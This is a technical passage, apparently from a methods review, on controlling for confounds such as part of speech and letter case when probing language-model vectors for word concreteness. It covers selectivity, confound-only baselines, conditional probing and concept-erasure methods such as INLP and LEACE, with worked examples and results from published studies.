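In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to models with about 8 billion parameters, in six languages. They trained probes to predict a word's lemma and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For the control, they gave each word form a random label. Linear probes for English inflection were right more than 90% of the time in nearly every layer, and selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani conclude that inflection remains easy to read throughout the models.

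Part of speech alone could produce selectivity in that range. Each of the eight inflection labels in the English data belongs to only one part of speech. Nouns have two (singular and plural), and verbs and adjectives have three each. A probe that detected only part of speech could predict "singular" for every noun, "base form" for every verb and "positive" (the plain form, such as *big*) for every adjective, and it would be right for about 73% of the words. On random labels, its accuracy would be about 13% if all eight labels were equally common, or about 36% if they had the same frequencies as the real labels. Its selectivity would therefore be about 0.60 or 0.36.

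Plain accuracy is more informative here. Halfway through BERT, the linear probe classified 97.7% of words correctly, far more than part of speech can explain. Averaged across layers, it also identified 98% of plurals and 97% of past-tense forms, so it could distinguish forms within the same part of speech. If Li and Subramani had shuffled the labels within each part of speech, the control would have scored at least 73%, and selectivity would have been no more than about 0.25. Even that selectivity could partly reflect spelling rather than grammar, since many of these forms end in *-s* or *-ed*.

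The results for lemmas show the opposite problem, because the control's design makes selectivity low. Linear probes often identified the lemma with at least 80% accuracy in early layers, but Li and Subramani describe the selectivity as close to zero and attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. In English, however, selectivity was mostly between 0.1 and 0.18 after the first layer. It was almost zero in Chinese, where the data contain 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lemmas. With practically one form per lemma, giving each form a random label does little more than rename the lemmas, so the control is about as easy as the real task. Russian has nearly three forms per lemma, and its selectivity reached 0.22. Turkish has slightly more, but its selectivity was mostly near zero, so other factors must matter too.

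The inflection results also help to interpret the order of properties that Tikhomirova and Wulff found. In the English data, a word's inflection label determines its part of speech, so part of speech must be at least as easy to read as inflection in every layer. Its contribution to a concreteness score should then be fairly even across the layers, which makes it an unlikely explanation for concreteness peaking later than frequency. This evidence is indirect because the two studies used mostly different models and different ways of getting a vector. A direct test would repeat the shuffle within each part of speech at every layer and check whether the peak stays in the same place.

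## Baselines and conditional probing

Shuffling labels within groups of words shows indirectly how much a probe can achieve through part of speech and letter case. A more direct test is a confound-only baseline, a probe trained on a few facts about each word, such as its part of speech, its ending and whether it is capitalised, without the language model's vectors. If this baseline predicts the semantic label nearly as well as a probe trained on the vectors, a high score for the vectors is weak evidence that they encode meaning.

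### Predicting concreteness without vectors

Charbonnier and Wartena (2019), in *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, ran such a test on 32,783 English words from the concreteness survey by Brysbaert and colleagues. They used WordNet entries to divide each word among parts of speech, so a word that can be a noun or a verb counted partly as each. They also recorded which of the 200 most common one- to four-letter endings each word had, but not its letter case. They compared these grammatical inputs with two older sets of word vectors, fastText and GoogleNews, which have one vector per word. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with human ratings for words outside the training data.

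| Input | fastText | GoogleNews |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech and suffix | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Vectors | 0.905 | 0.856 |
| Vectors and suffix | 0.908 | 0.872 |
| Vectors and part of speech | 0.908 | 0.870 |
| All three | 0.911 | 0.879 |

Adding grammar to the fastText vectors raised the correlation only from 0.905 to 0.911. This doesn't mean that grammar hardly matters, because the vectors may already contain most of the same information. Squaring the correlations gives a rough division of the variance in the ratings. If $R^2_G$, $R^2_V$ and $R^2_{GV}$ are the shares of variance that the grammatical inputs, the vectors and both together explain, then

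$$\text{only vectors}=R^2_{GV}-R^2_G,\qquad \text{only grammar}=R^2_{GV}-R^2_V,\qquad \text{shared}=R^2_G+R^2_V-R^2_{GV}.$$

| Share of variance | fastText | GoogleNews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vectors explain it | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Only part of speech and suffix explain it | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Shared | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Unexplained | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Either set of inputs can predict the shared part, so these figures give no basis for attributing it to one of them. The model may have detected from the vector for *hammer* that the word is a noun, or it may have detected something about hammers that tends to go with being a noun. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) notes that the same correlations can arise, and the same statistical test applies, whether a control variable is a confound, a step in the process under study or just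 a competing predictor. The division therefore gives only a range for fastText, from 0.47 if all of the shared part is attributed to grammar to 0.82 if all of it is attributed to the vectors.

The shares are approximate for two reasons. First, a correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. The model predicted 5.32 for *watermelon* on a scale that stops at 5, and a model whose predictions were all a point too high would have the same correlation as an accurate one. A squared correlation is the $R^2$ the predictions would have after the best rescaling, so it can be higher than the real $R^2$. Second, the formulas work best for ordinary linear regression, where an extra input can't worsen the fit to the training data. Charbonnier and Wartena used support-vector regression, which can fit curves and limits its own complexity, and they describe only one choice of settings. If those settings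 suited the vectors better than the grammatical inputs, 0.604 underestimates how well the grammatical inputs can predict the ratings.

The shared part can be negative. In the earlier list of capitalised nouns, lower-case verbs, lower-case nouns and capitalised verbs, neither part of speech nor letter case explains any of the concreteness on its own, but together they explain all of it. The formula therefore gives a shared part of −1.

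Charbonnier and Wartena also tested the model on 925 nouns from a 1968 survey, none of which were in its training data. With fastText vectors and the grammatical inputs, the correlation was 0.902, almost as high as on the mixed list. Because the test words were all nouns, differences between nouns and other words can't explain this correlation, though endings such as *-ness* might still have helped. It is therefore stronger evidence than the overall correlation that the vectors encode concreteness.

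### Baselines for other properties

A baseline can also be evidence against a grammatical explanation. Language models receive tokens instead of letters, but Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, found that a probe could often tell from a token's starting vector whether the token contained a given letter. On a scale where guessing scores about 50, the probe scored 93.7 with vectors from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 48.4 with random vectors.

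A probe for the letter *y* could plausibly do well just by detecting adverbs, because *y* occurs in 85% of adverbs but only about 12% of American English words overall. The four tokens that the probe was most confident contained a *y* were *lly*, *selectively*, *subtly* and *mechanically*.

To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained the same kind of probe using only grammatical tags and tags for names of people, places and so on. With tags from standard software, the probe scored 52.3 on average, compared with 49.7 for its random control. Because that software tags whole words, they also built a tagger for tokens, which raised the score to 61.2. Both baselines did best on the letters *s*, *y* and *e*, which often occur in grammatical endings.

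The second baseline may be too high, because Kaushal and Mahowald trained the tagger on GPT-J's own vectors. The probabilities it produced could contain information about spelling as well as grammar. With these probabilities, the probe scored 53.5 even on *q*, which has little to do with English grammar, compared with 43.8 for the standard tags. But even the higher baseline is more than 30 points below GPT-J's score, so grammar can explain only a small part of the information about letters in the vectors.

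Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied similar baselines to published probes of large language models. Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe covers is

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

One of the probes, by Gurnee and Tegmark, predicted the coordinates of places from Llama 2's representations of their names. Garg's baseline used only counts of short letter sequences in the names. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world, and the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the baselines and a perfect score for world and US places. For places in New York City, the baseline reached 0.33, while the published probes reached 0.22 with the smaller model and 0.36 with the larger one. These names often contain boroughs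 and numbers, so the scores don't show that the models have a map of the city.

A baseline that matches the probe doesn't prove that the representation lacks the property. Garg's text-only baselines predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from a conversation with 92% to 98% accuracy, about the same as the published probes. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so any method could succeed, and Garg concludes that the accuracies can't show whether the model represents the attributes.

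Testing a probe on data where the confound doesn't help is more informative. A text-only baseline trained on true and false comparisons of numbers scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations, where guessing scores 50%. Published probes for truth scored 97% on the same transfer. A similar test for concreteness would train a probe on nouns and test it on verbs. A probe that had learned only to detect nouns could not rank the verbs by concreteness.

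### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract the baseline's score from the vectors' score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that this can hide information. Suppose the vectors revealed a word's part of speech only in ambiguous cases, such as *book*, and not for *hammer* or *justice*. A baseline that assigns each word its usual tag would score higher, so the difference would be negative even though the vectors contain information the baseline lacks.

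Conditional probing gives the baseline to the probe along with the vectors. If $B$ is the baseline, $R$ is the representation and $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros the same length as $R$, the result is

$$\operatorname{Perf}([B;R])-\operatorname{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

The square brackets join the two lists of numbers into one. The zeros only keep the input the same size, so a researcher can instead train the second probe on $B$ alone. The resulting score measures how much the representation improves on the baseline, and it isn't lowered when the representation lacks information that the baseline already provides.

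Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by how much probability the probe gives to the correct label. For a chosen family of probes $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers, the uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right],$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $R$. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that any probe in the family can achieve. Choosing between two equally likely labels involves one bit of uncertainty. Conditional probing estimates how far the representation reduces the uncertainty that the baseline leaves:

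$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R).$$

This quantity is called usable information because it depends on what the chosen probes can extract. Ordinary mutual information doesn't depend on the probe, so by that measure an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, even though no simple probe could find the topic in it. Usable information can't be negative in theory, since a linear probe can give the extra numbers a weight of zero, but in practice a probe with thousands of extra numbers and few training words can overfit and do worse than the baseline.

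The 1,000-word example shows how the two methods differ. The table shows how many bits of information an ideal probe could extract about whether a word is concrete. As before, the "sign of concreteness" is correct for 70% of the words in every group.

| What the vectors contain | Vectors alone | Vectors minus part of speech | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of speech | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
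| Only a sign of concreteness | 0.119 | −0.006 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.224 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The two methods agree when the vectors contain both the sign of concreteness and the part of speech. When the vectors contain only the sign, subtraction makes them look slightly worse than knowing the part of speech, while conditional probing detects most of the information they add. The choice of method therefore matters most for layers in which part of speech is hard to read.

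Hewitt and colleagues used the method to ask what context adds to a word. Their baseline was the word's vector before the model had processed the sentence. The results for ELMo, in bits, were:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
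| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, the second layer contained noticeably less information about part of speech than the first, but conditional probing halved that gap. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer does well partly because words are easier to identify from it. Differences of 0.01 bits mean little, however. Conditional probing should never give a lower figure than subtraction, but it did for sentiment in layer 1, so the estimates must contain errors of about that size.

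RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, showed a similar pattern. Subtracting the baseline suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the starting vector fades, while information from context lasts into deeper layers. Both methods gave the same trends for names and sentiment.

### Part of speech and letter case as the baseline

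A word's starting vector would be a poor baseline for a study of concreteness, because it probably contains much of what the model has learned about the word's meaning. Conditioning on it would show only what context adds. The baseline $B$ should contain only grammar and capitalisation if the aim is to find out what else the vectors contain.

The simplest version of the baseline has one column for each combination, such as lower-case noun, capitalised noun and lower-case verb, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe can't represent these combinations from separate columns for "noun" and "capitalised", because it can only add their effects. On the list where concrete words are either capitalised nouns or lower-case verbs, a linear baseline with separate columns would do no better than chance. If the vectors encoded the combination, a probe trained on them would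 beat this baseline and wrongly suggest that they encode meaning.

Researchers can add columns for endings, frequency and length. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which examined whether concreteness helps explain why people and models judge words alike, also considered how closely a word's spelling resembles that of its nearest neighbours. When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting a series in which each baseline contains the one before. A series for probing concreteness could start with part of speech, then add letter case, endings and frequency. Readers could then see which step reduces the vectors' contribution most.

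Subtracting the representation's performance instead of the baseline's measures something different. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gave a grammaticality probe the model's probability for each sentence as an extra input, and found no consistent improvement. This comparison measures what probability adds to the representation, $\operatorname{Perf}([R;B])-\operatorname{Perf}(R)$, so it can't rule out that the probe was already relying on probability. The paper suggests that the representations may already contain this information, and a separate probe could partly predict the probabilities from them. Likewise, adding grammar to fastText vectors barely improved predictions of concreteness, although the two shared about 0.35 of the variance.

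Adding the confounds to the probe's input and reporting the new score is also not enough. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) discuss this mistake in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, in the context of research that predicts a person's condition or experience from brain scans. In ordinary regression, researchers include a confound so that they can interpret the weights on the other inputs. But a probe's score measures the whole prediction, including whatever the confound contributes, so adding a confound usually raises it. Conditional probing avoids this problem by subtracting the baseline's score.

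Conditional scores from different word lists are not always comparable. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity. The conditional score fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gap between floor and ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation still covered 95% of that gap, so the lower score didn't show that it had got worse. The same could happen when comparing nouns with verbs, whose concreteness varies less, or a clean set of ratings with a noisy one.

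Noise in concreteness ratings is one limit on how much of their variance a probe can explain. Charbonnier and Wartena report that the ratings they used had a correlation of 0.919 with those in an older database, across 3,935 words. If both sets are equally noisy, about 92% of the variance in each is not noise. Part of speech and suffix explained 36% of the variance, and adding fastText vectors raised this to 83%. The vectors therefore closed about 84% of the gap between 36% and 92%. This figure is rough because it relies on squared correlations and a subset of the words, but it suggests that the vectors can predict most of the variation in concreteness that part of speech and suffix can't.

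### Regressing out part of speech and letter case

Instead of giving the confounds to the probe, researchers can subtract their effects from the data. Let $C$ be a table with a row for each word and a column for each combination of part of speech and letter case, and let $H$ be the table of representations. The calculation is

$$\hat\beta=(C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1}C_{\text{train}}^\top H_{\text{train}},\qquad H_{\text{adjusted}}=H-C\hat\beta .$$

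With these columns, the calculation amounts to subtracting averages:

1. Divide the words into a training set and a test set.
2. Average the training vectors of the lower-case nouns, then do the same for every other group.
3. Subtract the group's average from the vector of each word, in both sets.
4. Adjust the ratings in the same way.
5. Train the probe on the adjusted training data and score it on the adjusted test data.

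Suppose the average noun in the training set has a concreteness rating of 3.59. *Carrot* then has an adjusted rating of 5.0 − 3.59 = 1.41, and *hope* has one of 1.19 − 3.59 = −2.40. The average adjusted rating in every training group is zero, so knowing that a word is a noun no longer helps to predict its adjusted rating.

Adjusting only the vectors makes the probe look worse than it is. The original ratings still differ between nouns and verbs, and the probe can no longer predict that difference. If part of speech explains 26% of the variance, as it did in the vocabulary that Strik Lievers and colleagues studied, even a perfect probe for the remaining differences could not get an $R^2$ above 0.74. Adjusting the ratings as well removes this limit. With ordinary linear regression, the score on the training data is then

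$$\frac{R^2_{GV}-R^2_G}{1-R^2_G},$$

which is also the conditional score divided by the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. For fastText it is about 0.73, slightly lower than the 84% above because it makes no allowance for noise in the ratings.

Step 2 uses only the training words because including the test words can bias the results. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they calculated the adjustment from all 217 people, some predictions were significantly worse than chance. If a confound is closely related to the label, adjusting the whole dataset leaves almost no correlation between the features and the label. Any chance correlation in the training set must then have an opposite one in the test set, so the model learns a rule that fails there. Calculating the adjustment from the training data alone solved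 the problem.

*Family lexicon*, a study that used language models to analyse brain responses to names, followed this procedure to control for the names' written length. Participants supplied the names of people and places they knew personally, so the researchers couldn't match the names for length in advance. Instead, they estimated the effect of length from the training data in each split and subtracted it from the brain responses in both the training and test data.

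Snoek and colleagues found the opposite bias, scores that were too high, when they discarded people until gender and brain size were no longer significantly correlated. The procedure tended to discard people who were hard to classify. A matched word list could have the same problem, especially if researchers choose which words to drop in order to reduce a correlation. They can check by also testing whether the probe makes many more mistakes on the discarded words.

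Subtracting averages removes only the average difference between groups. Lower-case nouns may also vary more than verbs, or in different directions, and a non-linear probe could detect that. The subtraction can also create new clues. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) predicted which customers of a bank would open a deposit account. As an extreme test, they used the answer itself as the confound and regressed it out of the data. This should have lowered the score of a decision tree, a model that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, but the score rose from 0.75 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

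Shuffling the customers' data removed any real link to the answer and lowered the score to 0.48, but adjusting the shuffled data raised it to 0.99. Many of the features could take only a limited set of values, and the adjustment subtracted a slightly different amount for each group. Each group therefore ended up with its own set of values, and the tree could recognise the groups by these tiny differences. Small neural networks improved after the adjustment in seven of ten datasets, whereas logistic regression, a linear classifier, got worse, as it should.

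Representations are less likely to have this exact problem because they consist of numbers with many possible values. But Hamdan and colleagues found a second cause in features whose distribution is far from a bell curve, and language models often produce a few very large values. Using a linear probe reduces the risk. Researchers should also be suspicious if the adjustment improves a score. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small improvement after removing the effects of age, sex and education, and concludes that information about them had leaked into the data.

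### When the tags are wrong

All these methods assume that the researcher has recorded the confound correctly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates what happens when this assumption fails, using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 simulated days was 0.49. Controlling for the real temperature reduced it to −0.02. The real temperature accounted for 40% of the variation in people's ratings of how hot it felt, and controlling for these ratings instead reduced the correlation only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation was still statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

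When a confound is measured badly, more data makes false positives more likely, because the test becomes more sensitive to the part of the confound that hasn't been controlled for. In one set of calculations for 3,000 observations, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 16% of the time when the measurements were 80% reliable, and 48% of the time when they were 40% reliable. Studies of word meaning often use thousands of words, so a statistically significant conditional score is not enough to rule out a badly measured confound.

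Giving each word only its most common tag can mismeasure part of speech. *Can* is usually tagged as an auxiliary verb, but the people who rated it probably pictured a tin. If the vector encodes that *can* is sometimes a noun, a probe can use this to predict a higher rating. Conditional probing then counts the gain as information beyond part of speech, although it comes only from correcting the tag.

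In the 1,000-word example, suppose the vectors contain only the correct part of speech and the baseline's tags are wrong for 8% of the words. The vectors then appear to add 3.2 points of accuracy, raising the score from 66.8% with the baseline alone to 70%. With perfect tags, a real sign of concreteness added only 2 points. In bits, the false gain is 0.039, about two fifths of the 0.099 that the real sign added.

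Better tags are the most direct solution. If a study averages a word's vectors over 50 sentences, the researcher can tag the word in those same sentences and record how often it is a noun, a verb and so on. These shares describe the averaged uses better than a single tag does. Charbonnier and Wartena also used shares, but took them from WordNet, which may not reflect how often people use a word as each part of speech. However, better tags can't correct the ratings of words such as *can*.

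Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating an analysis under different assumptions about how reliable the measurements are. For tags, a researcher could change a random few per cent of them and see how much the conditional score rises. In the example, the false gain is 0.020 bits with 4% of the tags wrong and 0.039 with 8%, so it grows almost in proportion to the error rate. If adding errors to a real dataset raises the score steeply, the errors already in it probably account for much of the score.

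Letter case is easier to measure than part of speech, because the researcher can read it from the exact text the model received. When a word's vector is averaged over sentences, the baseline should include the share of those sentences in which the word is capitalised. A baseline that used only the lower-case form from the word list would miss capitals at the start of sentences and in names, which can still affect the average.

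## Removing part of speech and case from the vectors

Unlike balanced word lists and baselines, concept erasure changes the language model's vectors so that a linear probe can no longer recover a chosen property, such as part of speech. A researcher can then train a concreteness probe on the changed vectors and see how much of the original score remains.

Removing part of speech is only practical if it takes up a small part of each vector. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, compressed ELMo and BERT representations to fewer and fewer dimensions and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from them. Between four and ten dimensions, out of 768 in BERT, were enough to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The probe needed 26 to 256 dimensions to do the same for random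 labels on the same words. But when it could only use individual numbers from the vector, it needed more than half of them to predict part of speech. Researchers therefore have to remove directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers, because deleting a few numbers won't remove part of speech.

### Subtracting means

The simplest method is the regression adjustment from the previous section, which subtracts the average of each vector's class from that vector. It requires a tag for every word, including the test words, and if a tag is wrong, it subtracts the wrong average.

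Mean projection needs tags only for the training words, because it treats every vector in the same way. To remove the difference between nouns and other words, it finds the direction from the average other word to the average noun and flattens the vectors along it:

$$w=\mu_{\text{noun}}-\mu_{\text{other}},\qquad x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

If there are several tags, the method finds one direction for each by comparing that tag with all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested the method on gender in word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of an older iterative method, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

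### Iterative nullspace projection

The older method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It uses probes to find the directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

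If the rows of $W$ are the classifier's weights, step 2 multiplies each vector by

$$P=I-W^\top(WW^\top)^{+}W,$$

where $+$ marks a generalised inverse. This gives $WPx=0$ for every $x$, so the classifier's weighted sums are all zero. One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually correlate with the property too.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors from before BERT, using the words most closely associated with men and with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so most of the gender information remained in a form that linear probes could not detect.

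For part of speech, INLP can remove a large part of the vector, because each round may take out as many directions as there are tags. In *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors*, Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2021) ran it on vectors of 200 numbers, and it took five rounds of 40 directions each, 200 in total, so there can have been little left. They also found that the directions for part of speech lie closer than those for names of people, places and organisations to the main directions in which word vectors vary. Removing part of speech is therefore likely to remove much else that distinguishes words.

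### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as squared error or the usual loss for classifiers, can do better than a constant prediction if and only if the classes have different average vectors. Researchers therefore don't need to train probes to find the directions to remove.

Half of the proof shows that if the average noun and the average verb are the same vector, no linear probe can have a lower loss than a probe that gives every word the same score. A linear probe gives a word with vector $x$ the score $b+w\cdot x$, so its average score for nouns is the score of the average noun, and likewise for verbs. The two classes therefore have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing all the scores in a class with their average never increases the loss, and doing this for both classes gives every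 word the same score.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$x'=x-A^{+}QA\,(x-\mu),\qquad A=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Sigma_{XX}$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $A$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. $Q$ then picks out the part that correlates with the tags by projecting onto the columns of $A\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between vectors and tags. $A^{+}$ returns this part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from the vector. With 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 directions from BERT's representations, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

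A researcher can erase letter case along with part of speech by using the same combined tags as in a baseline, such as "capitalised noun". LEACE also works for continuous properties, such as the share of a word's occurrences that are capitalised, but its guarantee then covers only least-squares regression.

Another limit is that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the erasure, not for new words. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe scores at chance on that data by construction, so testing it there is uninformative. A list of a few thousand words gives only rough averages for vectors with thousands of numbers, so the vectors of the test words may still contain some readable part-of-speech information.

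Making the averages equal can also leave an accurate linear rule in place. Suppose that, along some direction, nine nouns are at 1, a tenth is at −9 and ten verbs are at 0. Both averages are 0, so a classifier trained in the usual way gives every word a 50% chance of being a noun. But the rule "anything above 0.5 is a noun" is right for 19 of the 20 words. This could happen in practice because many language models' vectors contain a few very large values.

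### When the noun and concreteness directions overlap

Erasing one property can leave a related one largely intact. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The size of the drop depends on how much the directions for the two properties overlap.

Suppose each word's vector in the 1,000-word example has only two numbers. The first is 1 for concrete words and −1 for abstract ones. The second is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words. Each also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

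| | Words | Average vector | Average position after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete nouns | 400 | (1, 1) | 0.54 |
| Other concrete words | 100 | (1, −1) | 1.31 |
| Abstract nouns | 200 | (−1, 1) | −1.31 |
| Other abstract words | 300 | (−1, −1) | −0.54 |

The average noun is at (1/3, 1) and the average other word is at (−1/2, −1). The direction from one to the other is (5/6, 2), which is the same direction as (5, 12). It leans towards concreteness because more of the nouns are concrete. Mean projection removes it and leaves only each word's position on the perpendicular line,

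$$t=\frac{12x_1-5x_2}{13}.$$

After the erasure, nouns and other words have the same average position, −0.08, but a word's position is now its concreteness minus a penalty if it is a noun. Before the erasure, a probe that used only the first number was right for 84% of the words. Now a probe that classifies every word above zero as concrete is right for 76%. Its accuracy is 70% for concrete nouns such as *hammer* and 90% for other concrete words. This is unavoidable with LEACE, because in two dimensions there is only one direction along which nouns and other words have equal averages.

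The erasure does less damage than the overall score suggests. For nouns alone, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 84% before the erasure. Most of the drop in the overall score comes from using the same threshold for nouns and other words, so researchers should also score the two groups separately.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever two labels are related. No method can hide one label from linear probes both in the whole dataset and within each class of the other label, unless it also removes the other label's linear signal. The example shows why. Let $m_C$ and $m_A$ be the average vectors of concrete and abstract words after erasure, and suppose that nouns and other words have the same average within each group. Two thirds of the nouns are concrete, so the average noun is $\tfrac23m_C+\tfrac13m_A$. A quarter of the other words are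 concrete, so their average is $\tfrac14m_C+\tfrac34m_A$. Hiding part of speech in the whole dataset requires these two averages to be equal, which is possible only if $m_C=m_A$. A linear probe then can't detect concreteness.

He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes only the average differences within each class of the label researchers want to keep. In the example, nouns and other words differ by (0, 2) among both the concrete and the abstract words. Removing that direction leaves the first number untouched, so the probe still scores 84%. Nouns still have a higher average on the first number, but only because more of them are concrete. If the vectors encoded nothing but part of speech, this method would leave nothing for a concreteness probe to use. It seems better suited to studies of word meaning than ordinary LEACE, but it needs the semantic labels, so researchers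 must calculate it from the training words alone.

So far the evidence for the new version comes from images. He and colleagues tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and on chest X-rays in which a visible chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. In every model tested on the photographs, the attribute they had tried to hide with ordinary LEACE was still detectable within the classes of the other label. On the X-rays, LEACE made the diagnosis less accurate, and the new version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar idea in 2020, when they trained the gender classifier in each round of INLP on people from a single profession, because gender could be hidden in the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, for example.

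### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT relies on part of speech to predict words. They used INLP to erase part of speech from the final layer's vectors, passed the changed vectors to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how far accuracy fell.

In one experiment the model could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94.1%. Removing 12 broad part-of-speech tags lowered this to 61.9%. INLP removed 264 directions to do this, and removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. Removing 45 finer tags lowered accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for random directions. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct tags and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the broad tags and 92.7% for the finer ones, which suggests that losing the tags caused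 most of the drop. However, retraining also helps by itself, so the comparison with the original model isn't exact.

When the word was hidden and BERT had to infer it from context, removing the broad tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. The effect varied greatly between parts of speech:

| Hidden word | Before | After | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78% | 4% | 73% |
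| Particle | 96% | 19% | 96% |
| Determiner | 82% | 17% | 84% |
| Verb | 47% | 35% | 45% |
| Noun | 43% | 34% | 39% |

With part of speech and case removed from the vectors, the model often predicted nouns and verbs where it had previously predicted function words, such as *rotate* instead of *and*. The removal had much less effect on nouns and verbs, which make up most of the word lists in studies of meaning.

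Erasing a property from one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The model could probably work out the tags again from the information that was left. A researcher who wants to probe for concreteness without part of speech should therefore erase part of speech from the layer being probed.

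Belrose and colleagues instead erased part of speech at every layer in turn, recalculating LEACE each time from the vectors the previous erasure had produced. They measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B went from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B went from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable from token frequencies alone. These models rely on part of speech, but models this badly damaged are not much use for studying word meaning.

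### Removing the wrong information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can remove information about the wrong property. Their proof assumes a favourable case where one set of numbers in the vector is enough to predict the unwanted property perfectly and another set encodes the property researchers want to keep. It also assumes that the classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the second set of numbers also helps to separate those examples, the classifier will use both sets, because this puts the boundary further from them. INLP then removes a direction that mixes the two properties, and later rounds can't undo the damage.

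Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that did not use the unwanted property, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the unwanted property was sentence length. As INLP continued, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and it fell faster when the two properties were more closely related. Stopping early could make the classifier start to depend on sentence length. In a dataset where the two labels agreed for 80% of the sentences, they stopped INLP when accuracy began to fall. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

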